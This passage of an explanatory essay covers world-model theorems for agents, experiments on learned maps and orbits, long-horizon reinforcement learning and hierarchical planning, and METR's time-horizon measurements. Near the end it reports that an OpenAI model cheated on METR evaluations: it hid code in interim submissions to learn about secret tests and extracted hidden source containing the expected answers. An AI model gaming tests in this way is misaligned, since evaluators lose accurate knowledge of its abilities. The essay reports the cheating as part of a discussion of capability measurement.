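The proof gives an algorithm for inferring P from the agent's behaviour. Suppose a robot pushes a swing door that sticks 20% of the time. The observer gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can turn left first and then have the door stick at most k times in 50 pushes, or turn right first and then have the door stick more than k times in 50 pushes. The goal has a depth of 101, with two steps for each push and one for the first turn. The robot can't influence how often the door sticks, so its first turn is effectively a prediction of whether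 the door will stick more than k times.

The observer sets this goal with k = 0, then k = 1, and so on. The chance that the door sticks at most nine times is 44%, and at most ten times, 58%, so a perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 10. The observer subtracts 0.5 from 10, divides by 50, and gets an estimate of 0.19. A robot with δ = 0.5 can choose the worse bet only if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It must switch at k = 9, 10 or 11, so the estimate lies between 0.17 and 0.21, well inside the bound.

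The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the door sticks once in 1,000 pushes, the same agent's error could be as large as 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the agent might not know that the door can stick.

An agent that is concerned only with the next step doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the probabilities that its actions will work, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. It would choose the same door whether the two doors opened 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. The need for a world model therefore comes from goals that take several steps.

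The researchers tested a simplified version of the algorithm on agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the method still worked because their average failure rate was low. Because the researchers built each agent around an explicit world model, the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model the agent has, but doesn't test whether an agent designed without one would acquire it.

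The word "contain" also has a limited meaning here. The theorem proves that the policy determines the probabilities, so an observer could calculate them by asking the agent enough questions, but it does not show that the agent uses them to plan. A table listing the right move for every goal and every history would contain a world model in this sense, although it would never predict anything. This weakens the theorem as a reply to Brooks. His reactive machine could still exist, but its reactions would have to encode as much information as a model does. Whether a system could more easily learn such a model explicitly and plan with it is a separate question, related to the difficulty of distant goals.

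### Causal links that the model can leave out

Even an agent that knows all these probabilities exactly may not know what causes what. Suppose the state includes both the air pressure and the barometer reading, and both take new values at each step. The probabilities give how often low pressure and a low reading occur together after each action. As in the vitamin survey, these frequencies fit an arrow from pressure to barometer just as well as one from barometer to pressure. If none of the robot's actions moves the needle, the robot can do as well as possible at every goal without knowing which way the arrow points, and it will go wrong only when someone else moves the needle.

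The agent in the 2024 theorem would have to know the direction of causation if both variables affected its utility, because it must adapt to changes that move each one separately. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new conditions takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals under the same conditions.

The recovered model does contain some causal information. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that its probabilities belong to the second rung of the ladder of causation, provided that choosing an action counts as an intervention. They give the chance of each next state if the agent does a. But they are generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions. An agent could control the pressure well without knowing which of the two versions of the storm equation was true, and so without knowing whether yesterday's storm would have come anyway.

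### Weaker assumptions

The 2025 theorem applies to an agent that sees its whole environment, never acts at random, and stays within its failure rate on every goal. Two papers from 2026 relax these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) requires a less general kind of competence. It also extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose partly at random, so an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising its choices.

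Nayebi replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret over a set of bets. This works because regret on a clear-cut bet measures how often the agent bets wrongly. If an event has an 80% chance, betting against it succeeds 20% of the time instead of 80%, a loss of three quarters of the achievable success. An agent whose average regret on such bets is 0.06 must bet wrongly about 8% of the time. It can fail badly on a few bets without affecting the conclusion much.

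The problem is harder when the agent doesn't see the whole state. Suppose a robot must bet on whether a closed cupboard contains a cup. A bet at even odds shows only whether the robot should think a cup is more likely than not, so a perfect record of such bets fits a probability of 60% as well as one of 90%. Nayebi proves that in some environments no number of these bets, on any event, would reveal the difference. Offering the robot a choice between betting on the cup and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning solves this, because varying that chance shows where the robot switches. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05.

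Nayebi's results also cover memory. Suppose the robot earlier saw someone either put a cup in the cupboard or take the last one out. The closed door looks the same in both cases, but the best bets are opposite. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories must lose one of the bets, so low regret rules out such a memory. This applies only if the robot is tested on the cupboard. Nayebi stresses that different tests require different internal structure, and that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep track of something the tests never depend on.

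### Does any real agent qualify?

Even after these relaxations, it would be hard to show that any real agent meets the conditions. In the 2025 setting, the observer needs a list of states, and a world with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 probabilities to recover. Nobody could write such a list for an office or a city, where conditions also change over time. The goals are also unusual, since people rarely ask a robot to make a door stick at most ten times in 50 pushes. Success at ordinary tasks therefore doesn't show that the robot would succeed at these.

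Current agents also tend to be competent in some areas and poor in others. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle only some changes to have learned only some of the causes, but their theorems don't establish how many. Nayebi proposes using the lottery method on the most advanced agents in real settings, since it needs no assumptions about how the environment works. That would give evidence about one event at a time rather than a guarantee about the whole world model.

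The theorems are easier to apply in reverse. If a system's picture of the world is badly wrong, it will do badly at some goal or under some change of conditions, even if it does very well at its usual task. Two experiments found this pattern.

### Directions without a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on routes between the pickup and dropoff points of New York taxi rides. In their data, Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each transformer was given a starting point and a destination, but no map, and learned to predict the next direction, such as "east" or "north".

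For start and destination pairs absent from the training data, the network trained on shortest routes gave a valid route 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The researchers could also read its current intersection from its internal activity with over 90% accuracy.

But getting the next step right almost every time is weak evidence that a program contains a map of its world. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it has no information about the board.

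They therefore looked at whole routes. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same onward directions. The network trained on shortest routes passed this test in only 10% of cases. To draw the map implied by a transformer's routes, the researchers had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a check, they put random errors into correct routes at the transformer's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

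The researchers then forced detours by randomly replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes under varying traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
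| Random wandering | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The failures are consistent with the theorems. The network trained on shortest routes performed well only on the kind of route it had seen, which did not require an accurate map, and changed conditions exposed the errors. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that correctly identified the legal directions after every possible route would have recovered the map completely. The network trained on shortest routes did so after ordinary routes, which leave out most of the ways a driver can reach an intersection.

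The network trained on random wandering had seen many more of these, and it coped with detours far better. The map reconstructed from its routes still contained impossible streets, and it passed the test of matching directions in only half the cases. A system can therefore be robust to one kind of change even if its model has errors that don't affect how it handles that change. This is consistent with the theorems, which require a full model only from an agent that can handle the full range of goals or changes.

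### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned the law that governs their motion. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, including in systems it had not seen.

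Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on examples of these forces and tested it on the rest. It predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly. They then used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions in each of five samples of other solar systems. The program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's, and three did not include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, distances and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

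The test may be part of the difficulty. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass when its sun is far heavier, so its positions contain little information about that mass, which is in the formula. That could explain errors in the size of the force, but not why distance dropped out.

The network did not need forces for the task it had learned. Kepler accurately described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be next. Predicting forces is a new goal that the original training never tested. The paper also describes a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. It often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed the same legal moves as the true one. The network had kept the information its task required and lost the rest, as Nayebi's theorems would lead one to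 expect.

The experiments count against the claim that learning to predict very accurately is enough to produce a model of the underlying causes. The theorems don't make this stronger claim. The orbit network was trained on 20 billion pieces of data, and its accuracy on the training task was nearly perfect. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, because the task would have been the same.

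Changing what the designers build into the network may help. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) revisits the orbit experiment because the reason for the failure was unclear. It reports that a transformer can learn the correct world model with simple, general built-in assumptions, but not without any. These assumptions need not contain much information about the law itself. In earlier work that Vafa and colleagues describe, another kind of network recovered the law of gravity from orbits after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. People supplied part of the answer in both cases, though apparently a smaller part in the newer one.

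## Why does learning get harder as the goal gets further away?

The theorems about general agents assume an agent that already succeeds at goals many steps deep, and they don't explain how a system could learn to do so. A learner has to come across a success, repeat a long series of actions with few mistakes, and work out which of those actions mattered. Each of these gets harder as the goal gets further away, but the remedies differ.

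### Finding a first success

Suppose a keypad has two buttons, and a door opens only after one particular sequence of 20 presses. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so a machine that presses at random succeeds on average once in 1,048,576 tries. Each extra press doubles this number, so a sequence of 30 would take about a billion tries. A cleverer algorithm hardly helps, because each failed try rules out only one sequence. Never repeating a sequence would only halve the average.

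Feedback along the way makes learning much faster. If a light comes on whenever the first ten presses are right, the machine needs about 1,024 tries to find the first half and another 1,024 to find the second. If the keypad instead shows how many presses have been right so far and resets to zero after a wrong one, random pressing would still take far too long. But a machine that remembers what worked can always open the door within 230 presses, because each wrong press reveals the right button for that position.

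A distant goal makes exploration hardest when nothing before it signals progress. Designers often supply such signals, as the makers of the Atari game Frostbite did by awarding points for each ice floe. They can also give the learner recordings of people reaching the goal, so that it doesn't have to find a first success by itself.

### Mistakes over many steps

Even a system that knows what to do may not do it reliably enough to finish a long task. If each step goes right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time. To complete 1,000 steps half the time, the system would need to get each one right about 99.93% of the time.

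This calculation assumes that a single mistake ruins the task, but a robot that drops a cup can often pick it up again. If the system notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps go permanently wrong, and its success rate over 1,000 steps rises from nearly zero to 37%. If each mistake only wastes one step, the system always finishes, after about 1,010 steps on average. If every mistake sends it back to the start, as on the resetting keypad, it needs about 2.3 million steps on average.

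Real mistakes aren't independent. Some attempts run into a confusing situation that causes many errors, while others don't, so more attempts finish without a mistake than the per-step error rate would predict if mistakes were independent. Per-step reliability is therefore a poor guide to what a system can complete unless we also know how its mistakes cluster and how well it recovers from them. This applies equally to language-model agents on long tasks.

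### Judging an action by a later estimate

The third difficulty is Minsky's credit-assignment problem. The most direct solution is to wait for the final result and credit every action with it. This is right on average but very noisy, because a good move in a lost game gets the same blame as the blunder that lost it. The longer the game, the more games the learner needs before the noise averages out.

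Many reinforcement learning algorithms instead estimate the value of each situation, meaning the total reward to expect from there on. They improve each estimate with the help of the next one, which is known as temporal-difference learning. Suppose a hiker expects a walk to take five hours. After one hour she reaches a hut, which she believes is three hours from the end. She can lower her estimate for the whole walk towards four hours without finishing it. In symbols, the algorithm moves the estimate V(s) for situation s towards the target

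r + γV(s′),

where r is the reward for the step just taken, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is the discount factor.

The weakness is that the target contains a guess. If the hut is really four hours from the end, the hiker has moved her estimate the wrong way, and anyone who uses it to plan a longer walk will make the same mistake. With γ = 1, errors of up to ε in each update can add up to as much as 1,000ε over 1,000 steps.

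A discount factor γ slightly below 1 limits how much error builds up over many steps. A reward k steps away counts for only γᵏ of its size, and errors shrink in the same way. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). But discounting also makes the agent short-sighted. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, a general learning system that uses γ = 0.997. Its accumulated error can't exceed about 333 times the largest error of one update, but a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only about 5% of its size.

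One test for learning agents is to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps. If the agent's discount factor γ is 0.997, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.3%, so at the start of the game the diamond counts for less than one part in 10³¹ of its full reward. Raising γ would give distant rewards more weight, but would also let more error into the agent's estimates of future reward.

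### A billion examples

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data overcomes the difficulty of learning to reach distant goals. It used offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting during training, so exploration played no part. The system had to learn to reach any goal state from any starting state in as few steps as possible.

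The four tasks came from OGBench, a set of simulated robot problems. In one, an arm moves eight cubes into a given arrangement. Two are versions of the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the last, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. The datasets contained up to a billion steps, 1,000 times the usual size. To isolate decision-making, Park and colleagues gave the systems exact positions instead of camera images and made sure the data covered the relevant situations.

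None of the four standard algorithms tested solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. IQL and SAC+BC learn values by temporal differences, CRL learns them without temporal differences, and flow BC only imitates the recordings. The algorithms' scores often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Enlarging the network for SAC+BC up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but was nowhere near enough. The same algorithms could solve versions with fewer objects, using recordings made in the same way, so the recordings were probably not the problem.

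To find out whether distance was the cause, Park and colleagues built a task much like the resetting keypad. It has a row of 256 to 4,096 states, and in each state one of two actions moves the agent forward while the other sends it back to the start. The training data covered all states and actions evenly. The researchers compared two versions of DQN, the algorithm that did poorly on Frostbite. The standard version updates each estimate using the next reward and the estimate for the next state. The other uses the next 64 rewards and the estimate for the state reached after those 64 steps.

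The standard version got worse much faster as the row grew longer. The two versions had similar errors against their immediate targets, but the standard version's errors against the true values were much larger and grew with distance from the goal. Each estimate was consistent with its neighbour, even when it was far from the true value. In a row of 512 states, the standard version passes information back through about 511 updates and the other through about eight. If each update added an error of 0.01 steps, the total error would be about 5 steps for the standard version and 0.08 for the other. At the start of the row, the right action is only one step better than the wrong one, so an error of 5 steps could easily hide the difference if it affected the two actions unequally.

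Larger networks and different training settings helped little or not at all. Park and colleagues say they can't rule out a setting that would work, perhaps with a much larger network and slower training, and they note that theoretical work suggests the difficulty is not fundamental. Their result is therefore about how present algorithms scale and, unlike the causal hierarchy theorem, is not an impossibility proof.

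### How SHARSA shortens the distance

Values are only half of the problem. Even with perfect values, a network has to learn which action suits every combination of situation and goal, and for a distant goal this can depend on the layout of the whole maze. Park and colleagues therefore designed SHARSA to shorten both chains:

- A high-level network learns from the recordings which states tend to come n steps later on the way to a given goal. It proposes several of these as subgoals.
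- A value network scores each proposal. It learns in jumps of n steps, with the target Σγⁱrᵢ + γⁿV(sₙ), which is the discounted reward over the jump plus the estimated value of the state where it ends.
- A low-level network imitates the recorded actions that led to the winning subgoal.

Each half of this design helped on its own. Giving SAC+BC longer jumps, and changing nothing else, clearly improved its scores on many tasks. Splitting the imitation network into two levels helped on different tasks, including the eight cubes, where the one-level version had failed completely. Only SHARSA and a variant that also scores the low-level actions made real progress on all four tasks.

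It didn't master them, however, and more data sometimes failed to raise its score. Using longer jumps also means assuming that the people or programs being recorded acted sensibly within each stretch, because the algorithm credits the subgoal with whatever happened on the way. Two levels reduce the accumulation but don't remove it. A task of 10,000 steps can become 100 jumps of 100 steps, but in a task of a million steps, at least one level must handle 1,000 or more. Park and colleagues leave open how to add more levels in a simple way that scales.

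### Acting in larger units

Acting in larger units is a much older idea than SHARSA. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed the options framework, in which an agent chooses at each point between a single action and an option, a course of action that lasts several steps. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, defines an option by the situations in which it can start, the policy it follows, and a rule for when it ends. For the traveller with the noon flight, "take a taxi to the airport" can start wherever there are taxis, consists of hailing one and giving directions, and ends at the terminal. If options last 20 steps on average, a task of 1,000 steps needs only 50 decisions, and credit for the result has to pass back through only those 50.

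Options work well when a person writes them, but getting a machine to find its own is difficult. Many early systems depended on hand-designed options, according to *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (2021). In the early 2000s, researchers looked for bottlenecks, such as a doorway that most routes through a building pass through, or grouped similar states and treated the borders between groups as subgoals. The 2021 system instead learned what each option should aim for and when it should stop, by checking which choices led to better learning across many tasks. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) called discovering options an open problem wherever the states are too complex to list in a table.

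How to discover good options is still an open problem, partly because researchers don't agree on what makes a set of options good. The 2025 overview lists several aims, including solving the present task, producing varied behaviour, helping exploration, and being reusable in other tasks. A doorway is a good subgoal for crossing a building but useless for cleaning one of its rooms. Because a subgoal's usefulness depends on goals the system may not have met yet, some researchers have agents choose their own practice goals.

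Discovering subgoals is also somewhat circular. A subgoal is useful if reaching it makes the final goal easier to reach, but to know this, the system needs a good estimate of how the final goal depends on an early step, which is the estimate it couldn't make. SHARSA gets around the problem by taking its subgoals from states that recorded behaviour has already reached.

### Learning from imagined play

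A world model gives an agent another way to handle distant goals by letting it try out actions without performing them. DreamerV3 trains three networks together: a world model that predicts the next situation and reward after each action, a critic that estimates the value of each situation, and an actor that chooses actions. The actor and critic learn entirely from sequences that the world model generates. When it acts in the environment, the agent follows the actor without looking ahead.

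The imagined sequences are only 15 steps long, since errors in prediction would otherwise pile up. Anything later has to come from the critic, through the target

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v + λRₜ₊₁],

where v is the critic's estimate for the next situation. With λ = 0.95, each target is a blend of 5% the critic's estimate and 95% the target computed one step later. Nearly half the weight in the target for the first step still falls on the critic's guess about the end of the sequence. So the world model supplies a lot of cheap practice, but the learner still builds its estimates from later estimates.

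Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents on the diamond task for 100 million steps each, without recordings of human play. All ten found at least one diamond during training, while none of the standard algorithms used for comparison found any. But at the end of training, the agents got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. The researchers had also made the task easier. They rewarded the agents for each of 12 items, from a log through a wooden pickaxe and an iron one to the diamond itself, and simplified the game's crafting menus and block-breaking. Discounting makes the diamond worth almost nothing at the start, so the rewards for earlier items must have provided much of the guidance.

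A successor, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without exploring or practising in the game itself (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It used ordinary mouse and keyboard actions. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Practice inside the world model improved on pure imitation, especially for the later items. Here too, people had broken up the goal, by giving the agent a fixed series of prompts for which item to get next.

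Compounding errors would produce a steep fall like the one from 90% to 0.7%, though diamonds are also rare and deep underground. Both systems succeeded at tasks tens of thousands of steps long, which is strong evidence that learning over such distances is possible when someone supplies the subgoals.

### Planning towards a picture

A robot can also use a world model while it acts. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) first learned from large amounts of video. Meta then used under 62 hours of robot arm recordings to train a second network to predict how a movement will change the scene. This network predicts a compressed description of the next image, which is much quicker than generating every pixel.

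The robot plans from a photograph of the finished task. It samples many possible movements, predicts the result of each, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the photograph, and samples again around them. After several rounds it makes the best movement, takes a new picture, and starts again, at about 16 seconds per movement. Because it replans from what happened, an error in one prediction doesn't carry over into the next plan.

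In two laboratories not included in the training data, the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of 20 trials, and a box in 65%. But for these tasks the researchers supplied two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and fixed in advance when the robot should switch from one photograph to the next. The system could not find these subgoals itself. When other researchers later gave the same planner only the final photograph, it failed every time with both objects.

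A robot arm can fail to reach a goal shown in a photograph if its planner looks for movements that make the scene look more like the photograph. To move a cup, the arm has to go to the cup, grip it and lift it, and some of these movements make the scene look less like the goal. Planning further ahead would solve this in principle, but the number of possible movement sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and the predictions get less accurate.

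### Planning on several levels

In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the researchers who exposed this failure proposed a remedy, a second network that predicts across longer stretches, up to four seconds on the robot. It uses macro-actions, short codes that each summarise a series of movements. The high-level planner searches for a few macro-actions that lead to the scene in the photograph, and the first predicted state along the way becomes the subgoal for the low-level planner. Predicting two seconds ahead takes up to 16 low-level predictions but only one high-level prediction. The low-level network was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the high-level network beyond a second and a half.

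With only the final photograph, the robot now moved the cup successfully in 70% of trials and the box in 60%. Its success rate at opening and closing drawers rose from 30% to 70%. The researchers also tested the method with other world models in simulation, on pushing a T-shaped block into position (Push-T) and on mazes it had not seen. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Distance to the goal | One level | Two levels |
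|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 25 steps | 84 | 89 |
| Push-T | 50 steps | 55 | 78 |
| Push-T | 75 steps | 17 | 61 |
| Maze | 5–8 squares | 100 | 100 |
| Maze | 9–12 squares | 84 | 95 |
| Maze | 13–16 squares | 44 | 83 |

As the theory predicts, the second level helps most when the goal is far away, though success on Push-T still falls with distance. In training, the system's waypoints are moments chosen at random or at regular intervals, so it doesn't discover subgoals in the sense of the options literature.

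A second level doesn't always help, however. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added one to a small world model called LeWM and left the original network unchanged. At 50 steps on Push-T, success fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. Replacing the planner's subgoals with real states from recorded attempts raised success to 73.3%, so the low-level planner was capable and the subgoals were bad. The high-level planner had been choosing macro-actions unlike any in the training data. For these, the model predicted an excellent final result reached through a badly wrong intermediate state. The taxi-route network had the same weakness, since its map was unreliable away from the routes it had seen, but here the planner's search also favours actions whose results the model overestimates.

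Caselli and colleagues then restricted the search to macro-actions close to those in the recordings. This raised success at 50 steps to 48.7%, and to 64.0% when the robot kept its original subgoals instead of replanning them. At 75 steps, the success rate was 32.7% with replanning, 22.0% with the original subgoals, and 18.0% for the one-level planner. They caution that larger models do better on the same task. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise identifies planning on a wrong model as the main way such systems fail.

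The largest recent gain comes from *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026). Earlier systems used the same compressed description of the scene at every level. H-JEPA learns a separate description for each level, and the higher ones only need to support longer-range predictions. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, the higher levels kept the robot's position but not the pose of its legs, which swing too quickly to predict far in advance.

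A planner needs some measure of whether it is getting closer to its goal. At the lowest level of description, almost every place in the maze looked equally far from the goal until the robot was nearly there. At the higher levels, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors. Success in the maze was 18% with one level, 39% with two and 73% with three, but fell to 63% with four. The three-level planner also used less computing power than the one-level planner. When Zhang and colleagues had a one-level planner measure distance with a higher level's description, success reached at most 31%, so most of the gain required the subgoals as well.

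The gain was much smaller elsewhere. On Push-T, two levels matched or beat one but three did badly, probably because the recorded episodes were too short to provide enough long training examples. The higher levels also dropped little detail when everything in the scene moved at a similar pace. A network trained to keep what is predictable can also keep the wrong things. In recordings from a real robot, where the room changed from one recording to the next, the network encoded the background and left out the arm. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training it to identify the movement between two images. They scored its plans for the real robot by how closely the plans followed a human operator's path, but no robot has yet carried them out.

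*PILOT* (2026), from the same month, did use real robots. It generates images of intermediate stages and plans towards each in turn, and it succeeded in 68.8% of attempts on average across four tasks. "Long-horizon" here means only a single job with several stages, which a person might do in one go. Gong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation*, also pair a network that generates images of subgoals with one that carries them out. Their system succeeded in 82% of attempts on a simulated benchmark under standard conditions and 67% under randomised ones.

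These systems still need a way to decide which intermediate states to aim for. *Dream What I Can* (2026) varies only the choice of subgoals and keeps the same network to move the robot. Subgoals spaced evenly through the task led to success in 72% of attempts on Push-T, against 62% for subgoals described in words. Subgoals chosen by their estimated value did better than either. But the system had learned from 206 demonstrations of Push-T, so the result doesn't show that it could choose good subgoals for a new task.

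## How long a task can present AI agents complete when they are given the goal?

Dreamer 4 could work towards a Minecraft diamond because people told it which item to get next. An agent built on a language model usually gets only a written goal and has to work out the stages itself. The model runs inside a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and turns. The model reads the goal and the history so far and proposes an action, such as running a program. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to what the model reads next. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or uses up its allowance.

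The best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can complete is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take, not by how long the agent runs, and agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people.

### From human times to a time horizon

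METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. METR hires professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long (√(2 × 8)). Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from testing the task.

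The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from the task's length. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the fit uses the logarithm of the human time, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from eight to sixteen. The curve is logistic and can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2. Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 1. The agent should then complete 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is four hours. These numbers are close to the ones for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important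 Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives four hours for its 80% horizon.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. METR reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length therefore explains only part of what makes a task hard for an agent.

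A long task in METR's sense must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. Growth has since been faster. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and other recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

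These growth rates are more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be between about 4 and 23. If METR's times are twice as long as they should be for every task, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would make the doubling time wrong too. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks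 would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

### Past the end of the ruler

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The set contains few tasks that long, so a handful of results determine the upper end of the curve, and small changes in those results have large effects on the estimated horizon. With β = 1, an agent that completes half of all 20-hour tasks has a horizon of 20 hours, while one that completes 90% of them has a horizon of 180 hours.

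The measured time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, depends almost entirely on how METR scores its cheating attempts. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

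| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The middle interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks. The usual rule probably understates what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get past a checker, which is a different skill. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

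METR has since relied on other kinds of evidence. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, is METR's latest update on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

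### Research work inside the companies

METR's tasks require less background knowledge and have clearer goals than most jobs. The people it hires to do them start with no knowledge of the project, like a new employee, and a program can score the results. The companies that build the models can measure something closer to ordinary work, because their own researchers routinely give tasks to agents.

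In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents succeed on their own.

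| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required code for running and serving models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same figures, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. It also mentions OpenAI's warning that better models don't account for the whole trend, since employees may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. The true gain is larger than the table suggests if employees now delegate harder work, but smaller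 if they have learned which jobs to avoid giving an agent.

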